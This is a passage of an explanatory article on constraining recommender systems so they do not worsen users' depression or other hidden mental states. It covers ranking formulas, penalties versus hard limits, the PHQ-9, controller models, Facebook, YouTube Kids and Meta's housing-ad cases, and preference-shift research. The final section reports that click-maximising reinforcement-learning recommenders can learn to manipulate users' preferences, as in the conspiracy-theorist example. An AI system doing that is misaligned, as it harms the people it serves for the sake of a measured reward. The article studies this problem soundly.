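# Safety constraints for recommender systems when the harm is to a user's hidden mental state

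## What a recommender optimises and what a safety constraint adds

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items (posts, videos, articles, products) a person sees on a website or app. Social networks, news sites, streaming services and online shops all depend on such systems. A recommender can offer items without a query, unlike a search engine, so it can show people things they could not have known to ask for, such as this morning's news. The idea goes back to filtering tools of the 1990s, and the need for it has grown with the supply of things to read and watch.

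Operators mostly tune recommender systems to increase behaviour they can record, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched. Some engineers and lawmakers want to add a constraint that the system must not damage its users' mental health. How much damage these systems do is disputed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024), a review by academics and engineers from several large platforms, describes the evidence on social media and adolescent well-being as mixed, with effects in both directions. Even an operator who accepted the constraint would have trouble specifying it. The system logs every click, so the goal of getting more clicks is easy to express as a formula. It does not log depression, and people disagree about what change in someone's mood would count as harm.

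### How a feed is made

Most large recommenders work in roughly the same way, according to Stray and colleagues, who draw partly on their own experience at the companies that run them. Moderators and automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude algorithm then narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment.

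Next comes ranking. For each candidate the software predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways, and combines the predictions into one number:

score = (weight 1 × probability of a like) + (weight 2 × probability of a share) + … + other signals

The other signals include the credibility of the source and whether an item tends to inspire people. The items with the highest scores go into the feed, often after a final reordering to avoid long runs of posts on the same subject. The platform then records whether the user clicks, lingers, scrolls past or leaves, and uses this data for the next round of predictions.

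The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a public example. Its owner xAI first published the code in January 2026 and a major update in May, according to the developer nisalrenuja (2026). xAI's *x algorithm* describes a system that follows the general pattern. The software gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and a weighted combination gives the final score. The codepointer newsletter's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* counts 18 probabilities and one further metric in the sum. Four of the weights are negative, so a post's score falls if the model predicts that the viewer will block its author. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, a commentary on an earlier release of the code, notes that platforms change such weights often and that Twitter had already updated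 the published file once.

Engagement is the usual word for the behaviour in these formulas. Stray and colleagues define it as a set of behaviours, produced during normal use of the platform, "which are thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, if older people read more slowly, a formula that rewards reading time will overstate how much they liked what they read.

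### Objective, penalty and constraint

A recommender's objective is the quantity it maximises. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet even if doing so lowers the objective. A penalty falls between the two. It is an amount that the formula subtracts from an item's score for some undesirable property. Penalties and constraints can sound alike in a press release, but they produce different feeds.

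In an invented example, three items each have a click probability and a risk score between 0 and 1, where a higher risk score means a greater risk to the reader. The hard limit bars any item with a risk score above 0.5. The penalty multiplies the risk score by a weight and subtracts the result from the click probability.

| Item | Click probability | Risk score | Allowed under the hard limit | Score with penalty weight 0.1 | Score with penalty weight 0.3 |
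|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.8 | no | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.4 | yes | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | yes | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Ranking by clicks alone gives the order A, B, C. The hard limit removes A, leaving B, C. A penalty weight of 0.1 leaves the click order unchanged. At 0.3 the order becomes B, C, A, and at any weight above one third it becomes C, B, A. A stays on the list at every penalty weight, so a reader who scrolls far enough will still see it.

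A high enough click probability can outweigh a penalty. If the click probability of A rises from 0.30 to 0.60, its score at a weight of 0.3 rises to 0.36 and it ranks first again. The hard limit still excludes it. However, the limit does not distinguish between B and C, so a feed full of items with a risk of 0.49 would pass. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would exclude all three items and leave the reader with an empty page. The result also depends on whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole feed. The average risk of the three items is 0.43, so a rule that kept the *average* below 0.5 would allow A.

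The negative weights on X are penalties in this sense. A post that the viewer may well block can still rank high if the predicted chance of a like or a reply is large enough. Large platforms have something closer to a hard limit in their internal procedures. Stray and colleagues describe numeric "guardrails" that limit how far a valued measure, such as the political diversity of a news feed, may fall when a team changes the product. These guardrails limit the changes engineers can make to the system, but nobody checks them against each feed that each reader receives.

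All of this takes the risk scores as given. An engineer might derive item A's score of 0.8 from the item's wording or from earlier viewers' reactions. But if the rule is meant to keep a particular person from becoming more depressed, the score should depend on how that person is doing now and how item A would affect them.

### Depression as a hidden state

A hidden state, or "latent state" in the technical literature, is a fact about the user that affects outcomes but that the system does not directly record. Depression is an example, and a fairly easy one to work with, because psychiatry has criteria for it and researchers have spent decades developing ways to measure it.

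The PHQ-9, a questionnaire, is one of the most widely used instruments for measuring depression. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested it on 6,000 clinic patients. Its nine symptoms include little interest or pleasure in doing things, feeling down, bad sleep, tiredness, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Patients mark how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from not at all (0 points) through several days (1) and more than half the days (2) to nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the lower limits for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

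Kroenke and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores of 580 patients with interviews by mental health professionals who did not know the scores. The interviewers found major depression in 41 patients, 36 of whom had scored 10 or more, so that cutoff missed few cases. But 103 patients in all had scored 10 or more, including 34 with some other depressive disorder and 33 with no depressive disorder.

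The PHQ-9 screens for depression but does not diagnose it. Its creators offered it as an aid to diagnosis as well as a measure of severity, but they expected a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a diagnosis. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, state that a positive result does not confirm a diagnosis. They also warn that the common practice of counting everyone above the cutoff as depressed can overstate the true rate by a factor of two to three. In the American health survey they reanalysed, 788 of 8,301 adults (9.5 per cent) scored 10 or more. Using a cutoff of 12 and their most informative assumptions, they estimated the rate of major depression at 4.1 per cent, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 8.2 per cent.

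A platform that gave its users the PHQ-9 would thus get a noisy score for the past two weeks, only from those willing to answer, with no indication of the cause. Platforms have plenty of behavioural data, and they can use some of it as a proxy, meaning something observable that stands in for the hidden state. Poor sleep, which is one of the PHQ-9 items, might show up as scrolling at three in the morning, but so might a night shift or a new baby. A hidden state has good observability if someone could infer it from what the system records, and it is far from clear that depression does. This is one reason to suspect that psychological systems are harder to constrain than physical ones such as boilers, which can be fitted with a pressure gauge.

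Proxies also become less reliable with use. Stray and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to change its meaning once people know that decisions depend on it, as when teachers start to teach to the test. Even a better proxy may be unwelcome. The same review describes a conflict between privacy, which is a reason for a platform not to try to infer whether a user has a particular disease, and the help that early information might bring.

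### The feedback loop

The person in front of the feed does not stand still. What someone watches today may alter their interests, their patience or their mood. The change affects what they click tomorrow, and those clicks affect what the system recommends the day after. Common designs leave this out, and treat a viewer's preferences as fixed facts for the software to discover. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue for writing the loop down explicitly, and they do it with two equations for each user:

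x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The top line is the state update. The function f takes the user's internal state x at time t, what the recommender shows, u, and everything else that acts on the person, w, and gives the state at the next moment. The bottom line is the measurement equation, in which g turns the same inputs into y, the behaviour the platform can record. Together the equations form a user model. The recommender has a matching pair of equations that take y as input and produce u as output, which closes the loop. For depression, x might be symptom severity, u the posts in the feed, y the clicks and pauses, and w a bereavement, a new medicine or a bad week at school.

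Dean and colleagues illustrate the equations with boredom. The hidden state is the viewer's attention span. It halves at every step but recovers with the quality of the video, so the new span is 0.5 × the old span + quality. Watch time is quality × attention span.

With videos of quality 1, the span and watch time both settle at 2. The span stays there because 1 plus half of 2 is 2. If the quality drops to 0.5, watch time on the first video falls from 2 to 1. The span then shrinks to 1.5, to 1.25 and on towards 1, and watch time falls towards 0.5, a quarter of its original value. An engineer who measured only the first video would record a fall of 1 and miss the further fall of 0.5, which is a third of the total loss.

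In this toy model, anyone who knows the video's quality can calculate the hidden attention span, ignoring noise, by dividing watch time by quality. There may be no such calculation for a psychological state. Dean and colleagues accept that some quantities in these models are hard or impossible to observe. Recorded behaviour is sometimes enough to determine the unknown parts of the equations. In other cases, several sets of values fit the data equally well, and collecting more clicks would not show which set is correct.

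Dean and colleagues count something as a model of this type only if the recommendations change the user's state. The influence is part of the definition, so a modeller who includes u in the state update has assumed it and must still confirm it with data. Most of the viewer models in their survey are about preferences and opinions, so applying the equations to depression requires a new f and a new g, and evidence for both.

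### Acting on a state that nobody can see

The standard mathematical framework for choosing actions under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process. A decision process is a series of choices, each of which brings some reward, such as a click. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and choice. "Partially observable" means that the software never sees the state, only signals that are more likely in some states than in others. The software therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every signal.

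Suppose a system starts with a 10 per cent probability that a user is in a low mood. The probability of a late-night session is 0.6 if the user is in a low mood and 0.3 otherwise (all these figures are invented). After one such session, the probability of low mood rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or about 18 per cent. After a second, it rises to about 31 per cent, provided the mood has not changed and the two sessions are independent signals of it. If late-night sessions were equally likely in both moods, the probability would stay at 10 per cent however many the system recorded.

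A designer can now state a safety constraint on the hidden state: the system must never make a recommendation after which the predicted probability of low mood exceeds 20 per cent. This rule limits the system's belief about the user's mood rather than the mood itself. If the figures 0.6 and 0.3 are wrong, or if the state update incorrectly predicts how a post affects people, the user's mood can worsen even though the system satisfies the rule on every screen.

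### Four questions for any such constraint

Engineers, psychologists, regulators and judges have come at this problem with very different tools. Four questions make their answers comparable.

- What exactly does the rule constrain? It may be the person's state, the risk score of each item, the make-up of the whole feed, or a feature of the product such as endless scrolling.
- What do people observe in place of the hidden state? Clicks, survey answers, labels on content and clinical records all stand at different distances from depression.
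- How do they separate the recommender's own effect from everything else in a person's life? In the notation above, this means telling the work of u from the work of w. A depressed user may seek out gloomy posts, so a correlation between the two leaves the direction of cause open. An experiment that assigns users at random to different feeds does better, provided that it runs long enough and measures the right outcome.
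- Who decided that the outcome is a hazard, that is, a condition of the system that can lead to a loss people have agreed to prevent? Stray and colleagues report that product teams typically choose the metrics. Their own account of how a company builds a value into its recommender begins after somebody has picked the value, and they list the question of how to pick it, with everyone's needs in view, among the major open problems.

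## A reading feed that must not deepen depression: the analysis of 2022

Engineers who design recommender systems lack the fairly settled idea of an accident that engineers who design lifts or brakes start with. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Leqi and Dean, 2022), a short machine learning workshop paper, examines the consequences, using the example of a feed that must not make its reader more depressed. Both authors later helped to write the user models of Dean and colleagues, which put some of the same ideas into equations.

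The workshop paper treats a recommender as a controller, like a thermostat. A thermostat switches the heating on or off, and a thermometer measures how the room responds. Similarly, a recommender algorithm shows recommendations to a reader, and the reader's clicks and viewing times are the feedback. Leqi and Dean concede that this language fits people with free will imperfectly. They use it to connect the problem to the literature on safety engineering, and add that they are not endorsing "mind control".

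### Four conditions for controlling a process

From W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the paper takes four conditions that any controller must meet.

- Goal: the controller has an objective and a set of safety constraints. Leqi and Dean note that much work in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, specifies only the objective.
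- Action: the controller can do things that affect the process.
- Model: the controller has a description of the process that gives its present state and predicts what each action will do.
- Observability: the controller gets feedback from which it can estimate the state.

The 2022 analysis then compares a car autopilot that steers, accelerates and brakes with Up-Next, an imagined system that recommends the next thing to read.

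| Condition | Autopilot | Up-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the destination efficiently without breaking traffic laws | Get a click without, for example, making the reader more depressed |
| Action | Steering and braking, with clear effects on the car's path | Choosing an article, with effects that are hard to define |
| Model | Laws of physics, refined with driving data | A black-box prediction of clicks, and no established method for mood |
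| Observability | Sensors that the designers choose and place | Mostly indirect signals such as watch time |

The action condition is weaker for Up-Next partly because friends, newspapers and other apps also influence the reader, whereas only the controller steers the car.

The model condition raises three problems. First, the designers must decide what the state includes. A car's state includes position and speed, but it is unclear whether a reader's state should include only the desire of the moment or also mood and long-term goals. Until someone settles this, nobody can judge how good an estimate of the state is. Second, the designers must describe how the state changes. For a car, physics supplies the broad outline, and manufacturers can build the car so that simple approximations hold. No such outline exists for a mind, and people differ. Third, if the designers try to estimate the pattern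 of change from data, they need some idea of its form, such as whether doubling the number of gloomy articles doubles the effect.

Leqi and Dean describe both kinds of system as partially observable, but a car designer who needs to know more can add a sensor. Psychologists have questionnaires for mood and happiness, but Leqi and Dean consider them too imprecise for the kind of analysis that engineers do on machines.

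The comparison makes driving look somewhat easier than it is, because an autopilot also has to predict something no camera records, the intentions of a pedestrian at the kerb. But if it predicts wrongly, the result is a collision at a known time and place, which investigators can study, whereas a depression that deepens over a winter gives them no single event to examine.

### Why a click is easier to specify than a mood

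Up-Next can log a click within seconds of showing an article. Engineers can use the log to check whether the system achieved its objective and to find errors in the model. If the model predicts a click rate of 30 per cent for a batch of articles and readers click on 10 per cent, the engineers will know by the end of the day. They can also attribute these clicks to the recommender, because a reader cannot click on a recommendation that the system never made.

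A model of clicks does not have to describe the reader well. For instance, it will miss a new hobby that changes what someone wants to read, but it will still increase clicks. Leqi and Dean suggest that this may be why modern recommender systems "work".

The constraint on depression has none of these advantages. The logs don't record when a reader becomes more depressed, so a model of mood can stay wrong for years with no data to contradict it. Depression also deepens in people who never open the app, so even a perfect daily record of everyone's mood would not show how much the feed had contributed. Because the constraint forbids the feed from causing someone to become more depressed, an investigator checking it has to estimate what would have happened with a different feed.

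### The constraint as a formula

Leqi and Dean leave the constraint in words. One way to write it down is:

choose π to maximise E[clicks | π]

subject to P(x(T) − x(0) ≥ d | π) ≤ P(x(T) − x(0) ≥ d | π₀) + e

Here π is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose items, and E[clicks | π] is the expected number of clicks under that policy. The hidden state x is the severity of a user's depression, measured at the start and at time T. The policy π₀ is a baseline for comparison. The second line requires that the probability of depression worsening by at least d under π exceed the probability under π₀ by no more than the tolerance e.

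For example, let x be the score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, d 5 points, T eight weeks and e one percentage point. If 6 per cent of users would worsen by 5 points or more under the baseline and 6.8 per cent under the new policy, the new policy passes. These figures are invented. In practice someone has to choose d, T and e, because the phrase "do not make the user more depressed" does not specify them.

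- State: depression, loneliness and a passing low mood are different things, and a feed might relieve one while worsening another.
- Scale: the PHQ-9 gives tiredness and thoughts of self-harm the same number of points, so two people with the same 5-point rise may be in very different trouble.
- Amount: a threshold of 1 point would pick up a great deal of noise. A threshold of 10 would miss someone who went from 9 to 18, that is, from mild to moderately severe depression.
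- Time span: a questionnaire about the past two weeks cannot isolate one bad evening. A much longer period gives the rest of life more time to intervene.
- Baseline: the reference might be a chronological feed, last year's ranking or no feed at all, and a harmful baseline makes for a lax constraint.
- Tolerance: on a platform with ten million users, one percentage point allows 100,000 more people to get worse.
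- Each user or the average: suppose that 5 per cent of users are especially vulnerable and that their risk rises from 20 to 36 per cent, while nobody else's changes. That alone takes the average from 6 to 6.8 per cent, and the policy still passes.

A rule that protected each user separately would forbid the last of these outcomes, but it would be harder to check. Each person gets only one feed during those eight weeks, so nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with the other. Randomly assigning many people to the two feeds gives an estimate of the average difference, but not the difference for each person.

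The operator must also decide how to account for people who leave. If the feed drives distressed users off the platform and the operator measures only those who remain, the figures will improve. Leqi and Dean hold that ethicists, designers, users and lawmakers need to decide together what counts as a hazard, and safety engineers have developed procedures for that kind of discussion.

### Seven clicks in twenty

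Suppose everyone has agreed on these choices, but Up-Next can observe only clicks. In an invented population, 10 per cent of readers are in a low mood. They click on 32 per cent of the articles they see, and other readers click on 30 per cent. One reader sees 20 articles and clicks on 7.

The question is how much more probable this record is for a reader in a low mood than for anyone else. The ratio of the two probabilities is:

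(0.32 / 0.30)^7 × (0.68 / 0.70)^13 ≈ 1.08

Before the clicks, the odds of a low mood are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111. Multiplying by 1.08 gives about 0.120, which corresponds to a probability of 10.7 per cent. After twenty articles, the estimate has moved by less than one percentage point. Even a reader who clicked on all twenty would raise the estimate only to 28.8 per cent, and one who clicked on none would lower it only to 5.9 per cent.

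A longer reading record improves the estimate only slowly. For a reader who really is in a low mood, the estimate would reach 50 per cent after roughly 2,300 articles. At twenty articles a day, that is nearly four months, assuming the reader's mood stays the same throughout.

Ignoring mood barely reduces the accuracy of click predictions. A system that predicts the average click rate of 30.2 per cent for everybody is wrong by at most 1.8 percentage points. Engineers who train a model to predict clicks therefore have little reason to represent mood in it.

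Even a large platform could not tell from its average click rate alone whether a new feed was worsening readers' moods. If the feed raised the share of readers in a low mood from 10 to 15 per cent, the average click rate would rise from 30.2 to 30.3 per cent. A test with several million recommendations could detect that change, but better articles could produce the same rise, and a product team trying to win clicks would record it as a small success.

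The problem in this example is that 0.32 and 0.30 are so close. Real platforms collect much more than clicks, and some other signal might separate the two groups of readers better.

### Three failures and their causes

Leqi and Dean apply the four conditions to three publicised failures, and they describe the analysis as preliminary and based on news coverage. None of the failures is about depression, though one began as an attempt to improve users' well-being.

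In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research that found passive viewing was not as good for well-being as contact with other people. Leqi and Dean say the MSI metric gave priority to posts with long comments. They class the outcome as a failure of the model condition, because the company did not anticipate that promoting such posts would lead to anger. They think it plausible that long comments were only weakly linked to negative content during development, and that the link grew stronger after release.

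Their source, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, draws on internal company documents and describes the metric somewhat differently. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. The article does not mention comment length. It also describes a second motive for the change, a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

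The documents support the view that the model was bad in the first months. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. Publishers and political parties had meanwhile adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative as a result. A model of how readers respond to a fixed set of posts would not have accounted for this, because the posts themselves were changing.

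The diagnosis fits the later history less well. Facebook staff identified the heavy weighting of reshares as a cause and proposed remedies. In spring 2020 the company removed part of that weighting for civic and health information, after early tests in which the change helped reduce the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By then the company had the warnings and a partial remedy. On this account the goal condition had failed as well, because the company put the objective ahead of the repair.

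Some caution is due, partly because BuzzFeed, whose chief executive had complained that the algorithm rewarded divisive posts, made its money from Facebook traffic. A Facebook vice president, Lars Backstrom, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent. About fourteen months after the change, the journalism site Nieman Lab reported an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip in which divisive subjects had gained ground and "angry" reactions dominated many pages, but it added that such content might have risen anyway. None of these accounts estimates the effect on users' well-being, which was the stated reason for the change.

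The second failure concerns YouTube Kids. Leqi and Dean rely on a 2017 essay by James Bridle about violent and sexual videos on the service, and on a 2022 Wall Street Journal article about the clean-up. They say the company at first waited for viewers to flag bad videos and later switched to creators it had approved in advance. They attribute the failure to the observability condition not being met. A small child may not realise that a video is disturbing or know how to report it, so neither watch time nor flags would reveal the problem until an adult looked at the screen.

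Of the three examples, this is the closest to the depression case because the person at risk keeps watching. According to the paper, the company's remedy was to restrict what the system could show children, rather than to find a better way to detect their distress. This meant the company had to vet the content's suppliers instead of observing its viewers.

### A constraint on housing advertisements

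The third failure is discriminatory advertising. The original evidence comes from an experiment in *Discrimination through optimization*, for which Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook advertisements with the same target audience and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and those for taxi drivers reached one that was 75 per cent Black.

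To find out where the difference came from, the researchers also ran advertisements with pictures that were more than 98 per cent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. The stereotypically male and female pictures still went to measurably different audiences, which suggests that Facebook's automatic estimate of relevance was steering delivery before anyone had reacted to the content. Audiences also varied with budget, from over 55 per cent male for very cheap campaigns to less than 45 per cent male for expensive ones.

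Leqi and Dean place this failure under the goal condition, since US law forbids discrimination in housing and employment while the system looked for the people most likely to click. The experiment supports that reading, though the paper reporting it uses more careful wording. It calls the differences "skew" and describes the skew in job and housing advertisements as potentially discriminatory in a legal sense. It does not generalise from the advertisements in the experiment to all others.

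The legal settlement that followed is more useful for the depression problem than the failure itself, because it produced a working constraint with a baseline and a tolerance. In June 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements and settled within days, in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Meta agreed to build a system that would make the audience an advertisement reached more like the audience eligible to see it.

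*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for "variance". It compares each group's share of the advertisement's impressions (the times it appeared on a screen) with that group's baseline, which is its share of all the advertising impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences across groups, such as men and women. If the baseline is 50 per cent men and 50 per cent women and the advertisement's impressions go 40 per cent to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is 10 per cent.

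The tolerances appear in a January 2023 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. By the end of that year, the variance had to be at most 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements by sex, and for 81.0 per cent by estimated race. Meta does not record race, so it infers a probability from the user's surname and postal code. A constraint on something hidden is therefore possible in practice, at least when the law has already named the outcome and an outside reviewer checks the figures.

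Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the reviewer found Meta had met the agreed standard. Imana and colleagues tested the system independently. They ran pairs of identical advertisements and declared one in each pair to be about housing so that the constraint would apply to it. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the constraint and below 10 per cent with it.

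They also found that the wording allowed odd results. The formula counts impressions, so an advertisement that appeared once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero against an even baseline. The terms also did not require that anyone see more advertisements than before. Across all 36 pairs, the constraint reduced the number of people reached by 9.82 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02 per cent. In four of six comparisons for an advertisement that would otherwise have gone mainly to Black women, both groups saw less of it. A rule that limited the gap in depression between vulnerable users and everyone else would have the same weakness, since a platform could close the gap by making everyone else more depressed.

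Housing advertisements are still a much easier case than mood, because an advertisement does not change the race or sex of the person who sees it. Meta's engineers could estimate the hidden attribute once and count impressions, without modeling any effect of the recommendations on it.

Citing an American statute of 1996, Leqi and Dean also wrote that existing laws "do not offer constraints on content curation", meaning the selection and ordering that recommender systems do. That remark is now out of date. Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act includes negative effects on minors and on mental well-being among the risks it covers, according to a text on the website of the Social Science Research Council. British legislation and American court cases have since addressed the design of feeds as well. Their other observation, that very few laws translate straightforwardly into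 technical specifications, holds up better. Article 34 mentions well-being, but that summary gives no scale, amount or tolerance for it.

### Whether clicks are the right goal

Leqi and Dean call Up-Next's objective "rather clear" because it depends on behaviour that the system records. The engineers therefore know which number to raise, but not whether raising it benefits readers.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a host who must decide whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest loves chips or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

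The mathematical model divides a user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one continues to the next item whenever the current item appeals to it. The thoughtful one knows how much the user really wants to read, but decides whether to continue only when the impulse is absent. It also decides whether to open the app, taking the risk of overindulgence into account.

In an invented example, each article is worth 0.2 more than the reader's next best use of the time until the reader has had enough, and each further article leaves the reader worse off by 1. The reader wants 10 articles per visit on average. If p is the chance that the reader continues to the next article on impulse, the reader sees an average of p / (1 − p) unwanted articles per visit in the model.

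| Chance of impulse, p | Wanted articles | Unwanted articles | Recorded total | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 | −0.3 |

As the articles become harder to resist, the recorded total rises and the value of a visit falls. The last row would never appear in the logs, because a reader who expects a visit to leave them worse off stays away, and reading drops from about 12 articles to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey".

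A rise in reading may also mean that the reader is better off. Starting from the second row, suppose that the articles become more worthwhile and the reader wants 10.9 of them, with one unwanted article as before. The recorded total is 11.9, the same as in the third row, but the visit is now worth about 1.2. An experiment that counted only articles read could not distinguish the two changes. This is true even for a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume. An operator that sells advertising may have good commercial reasons to want clicks whatever they are worth to the reader, and for that operator clicks are a clear objective.

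The idea has since appeared in policy advice. *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, urges platforms to design for long-term satisfaction and well-being, and to disclose the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users.

If clicks are a poor measure of value, then value is hidden too, so the objective and the constraint are more alike than the comparison with the autopilot suggests. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to estimate value on Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treated it as a yes-or-no fact about each notification Twitter's algorithm sent a user, and linked it to the recorded behaviour through a network of probabilities. They used pressing the "See less often" button as an "anchor", a behaviour whose meaning is fixed by assumption. They assumed that a user who pressed it never valued the notification.

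From a starting probability of 0.5, a click raised the estimated probability of value to 0.652 and a reply raised it to 0.932, so a click counted as fairly weak evidence. The result depended heavily on the structure of the network. In an earlier version, the researchers had left out the fact that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, and a click lowered the probability to 0.316. They preferred the later version because its results matched what they expected of the different behaviours, but they did not check either version against what users said they valued. They also warned that if a platform observed only clicks, any measure of value built on them would deserve scepticism.

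The asymmetry between the two halves of Up-Next's goal is therefore smaller than it first appears, but some remains because readers can judge an article within seconds and press a button to say so, and they can't do the same for their depression. Both papers call for richer ways for users to give feedback. The closest thing to direct feedback about depression is probably an answer to the PHQ-9 questionnaire, but it was a noisy measure even among clinic patients, and it doesn't show how much the feed has contributed to a reader's depression.

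## Limiting shifts in a modelled user: penalties against a baseline

A reader's tastes are as hidden as their mood, but they are easier to infer from what the reader chooses. Someone who prefers cycling to football will usually pick the cycling article when a feed offers both. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use such choices to forecast how a recommender would change people's preferences before anyone deploys it. They then penalise the recommender for changes that depart from a baseline. The paper is relevant here as a fully worked attempt to limit a recommender's effect on a hidden state, although it concerns preferences rather than depression and they tested the method only on simulated users.

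The method is meant to limit induced shifts, which are changes in the user's hidden state that the recommender causes. Users also change on their own, for example by tiring of cycling, and the method has to tell the two kinds of change apart.

### Why changing the user pays

Suppose that a reader with broad interests clicks on 30 per cent of recommended articles, while a devotee of one subject clicks on 40 per cent. Turning the first kind of reader into the second takes 50 recommendations, and the reader clicks on only 20 per cent of those. The conversion costs 5 clicks, because 50 ordinary recommendations would have brought 15 and these bring 10. Each later recommendation recovers a tenth of a click, so the system breaks even after 100 recommendations. Over 600, the broad reader produces 180 clicks and the convert 230. (All these figures are invented.)

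A "myopic" recommender, which considers only the next click, has no incentive to start changing a reader's preferences. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over a long period can learn to do so, even if nobody intends it, because this is one way to raise the total. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences bring in more engagement than others: the platform may have more content to satisfy them, and strong preferences may produce more engagement than weak ones.

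*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one he sees −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100. His ratings sum to zero after two recommendations and to a positive number after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

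The 2024 paper also proves a result for a simplified case, in which a person has only two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy with a long enough planning horizon will cause the change.

Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create an incentive to show clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A recommender can also shift people's tastes without any long-term plan. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse an algorithm that assumes fixed preferences while its users' preferences move towards whatever it shows them. In their mathematical model, algorithms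 that mostly repeat what has worked can polarise users.

### Forecasting the effect of a new recommender

The 2022 method describes both preferences and items as lists of numbers. If v(t) is the user's preferences at time t and c is an item, the engagement value of the item is v(t)·c, which is high when the two lists point in the same direction. A rule then connects preferences with choices:

probability of choosing c ∝ (share of c in the selection on offer) × exp(b × v(t)·c)

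The number b sets how consistently users choose what they like. If two items are equally common and have engagement values of 1 and 0, the user is 2.7 times as likely to choose the first as the second at b = 1, and about 55 times as likely at b = 4.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows this rule. They consider some such assumption almost unavoidable, because otherwise the designer would have to infer from the logs both what people prefer and how they choose. The designer does not need to know how preferences change, since a neural network learns this from past interactions. Given the selections a user has seen and the choices they made, the network assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences at the next step. The choice rule converts these probabilities into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the recorded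 clicks.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designer starts from a user's real history. The new recommender produces a selection, the network and the choice rule generate a simulated click, and the software adds both to the history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences.

The method can also estimate how the same person would have changed with a different recommender, which no experiment can observe directly. One network estimates the user's original preferences from their later behaviour, and another simulates the same period with the other recommender. Comparing the same modelled user under two feeds separates the recommender's effect from other influences on the person, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on the accuracy of the model.

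### Two baselines and a penalty

Carroll and colleagues name some preference changes that they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat a large departure from these as a warning, without trying to define a harmful change. They use two baselines.

- Initial preferences: the user's tastes stay as they were at the start, so every change counts as a departure. The paper calls this "very crude", since people routinely change their minds.
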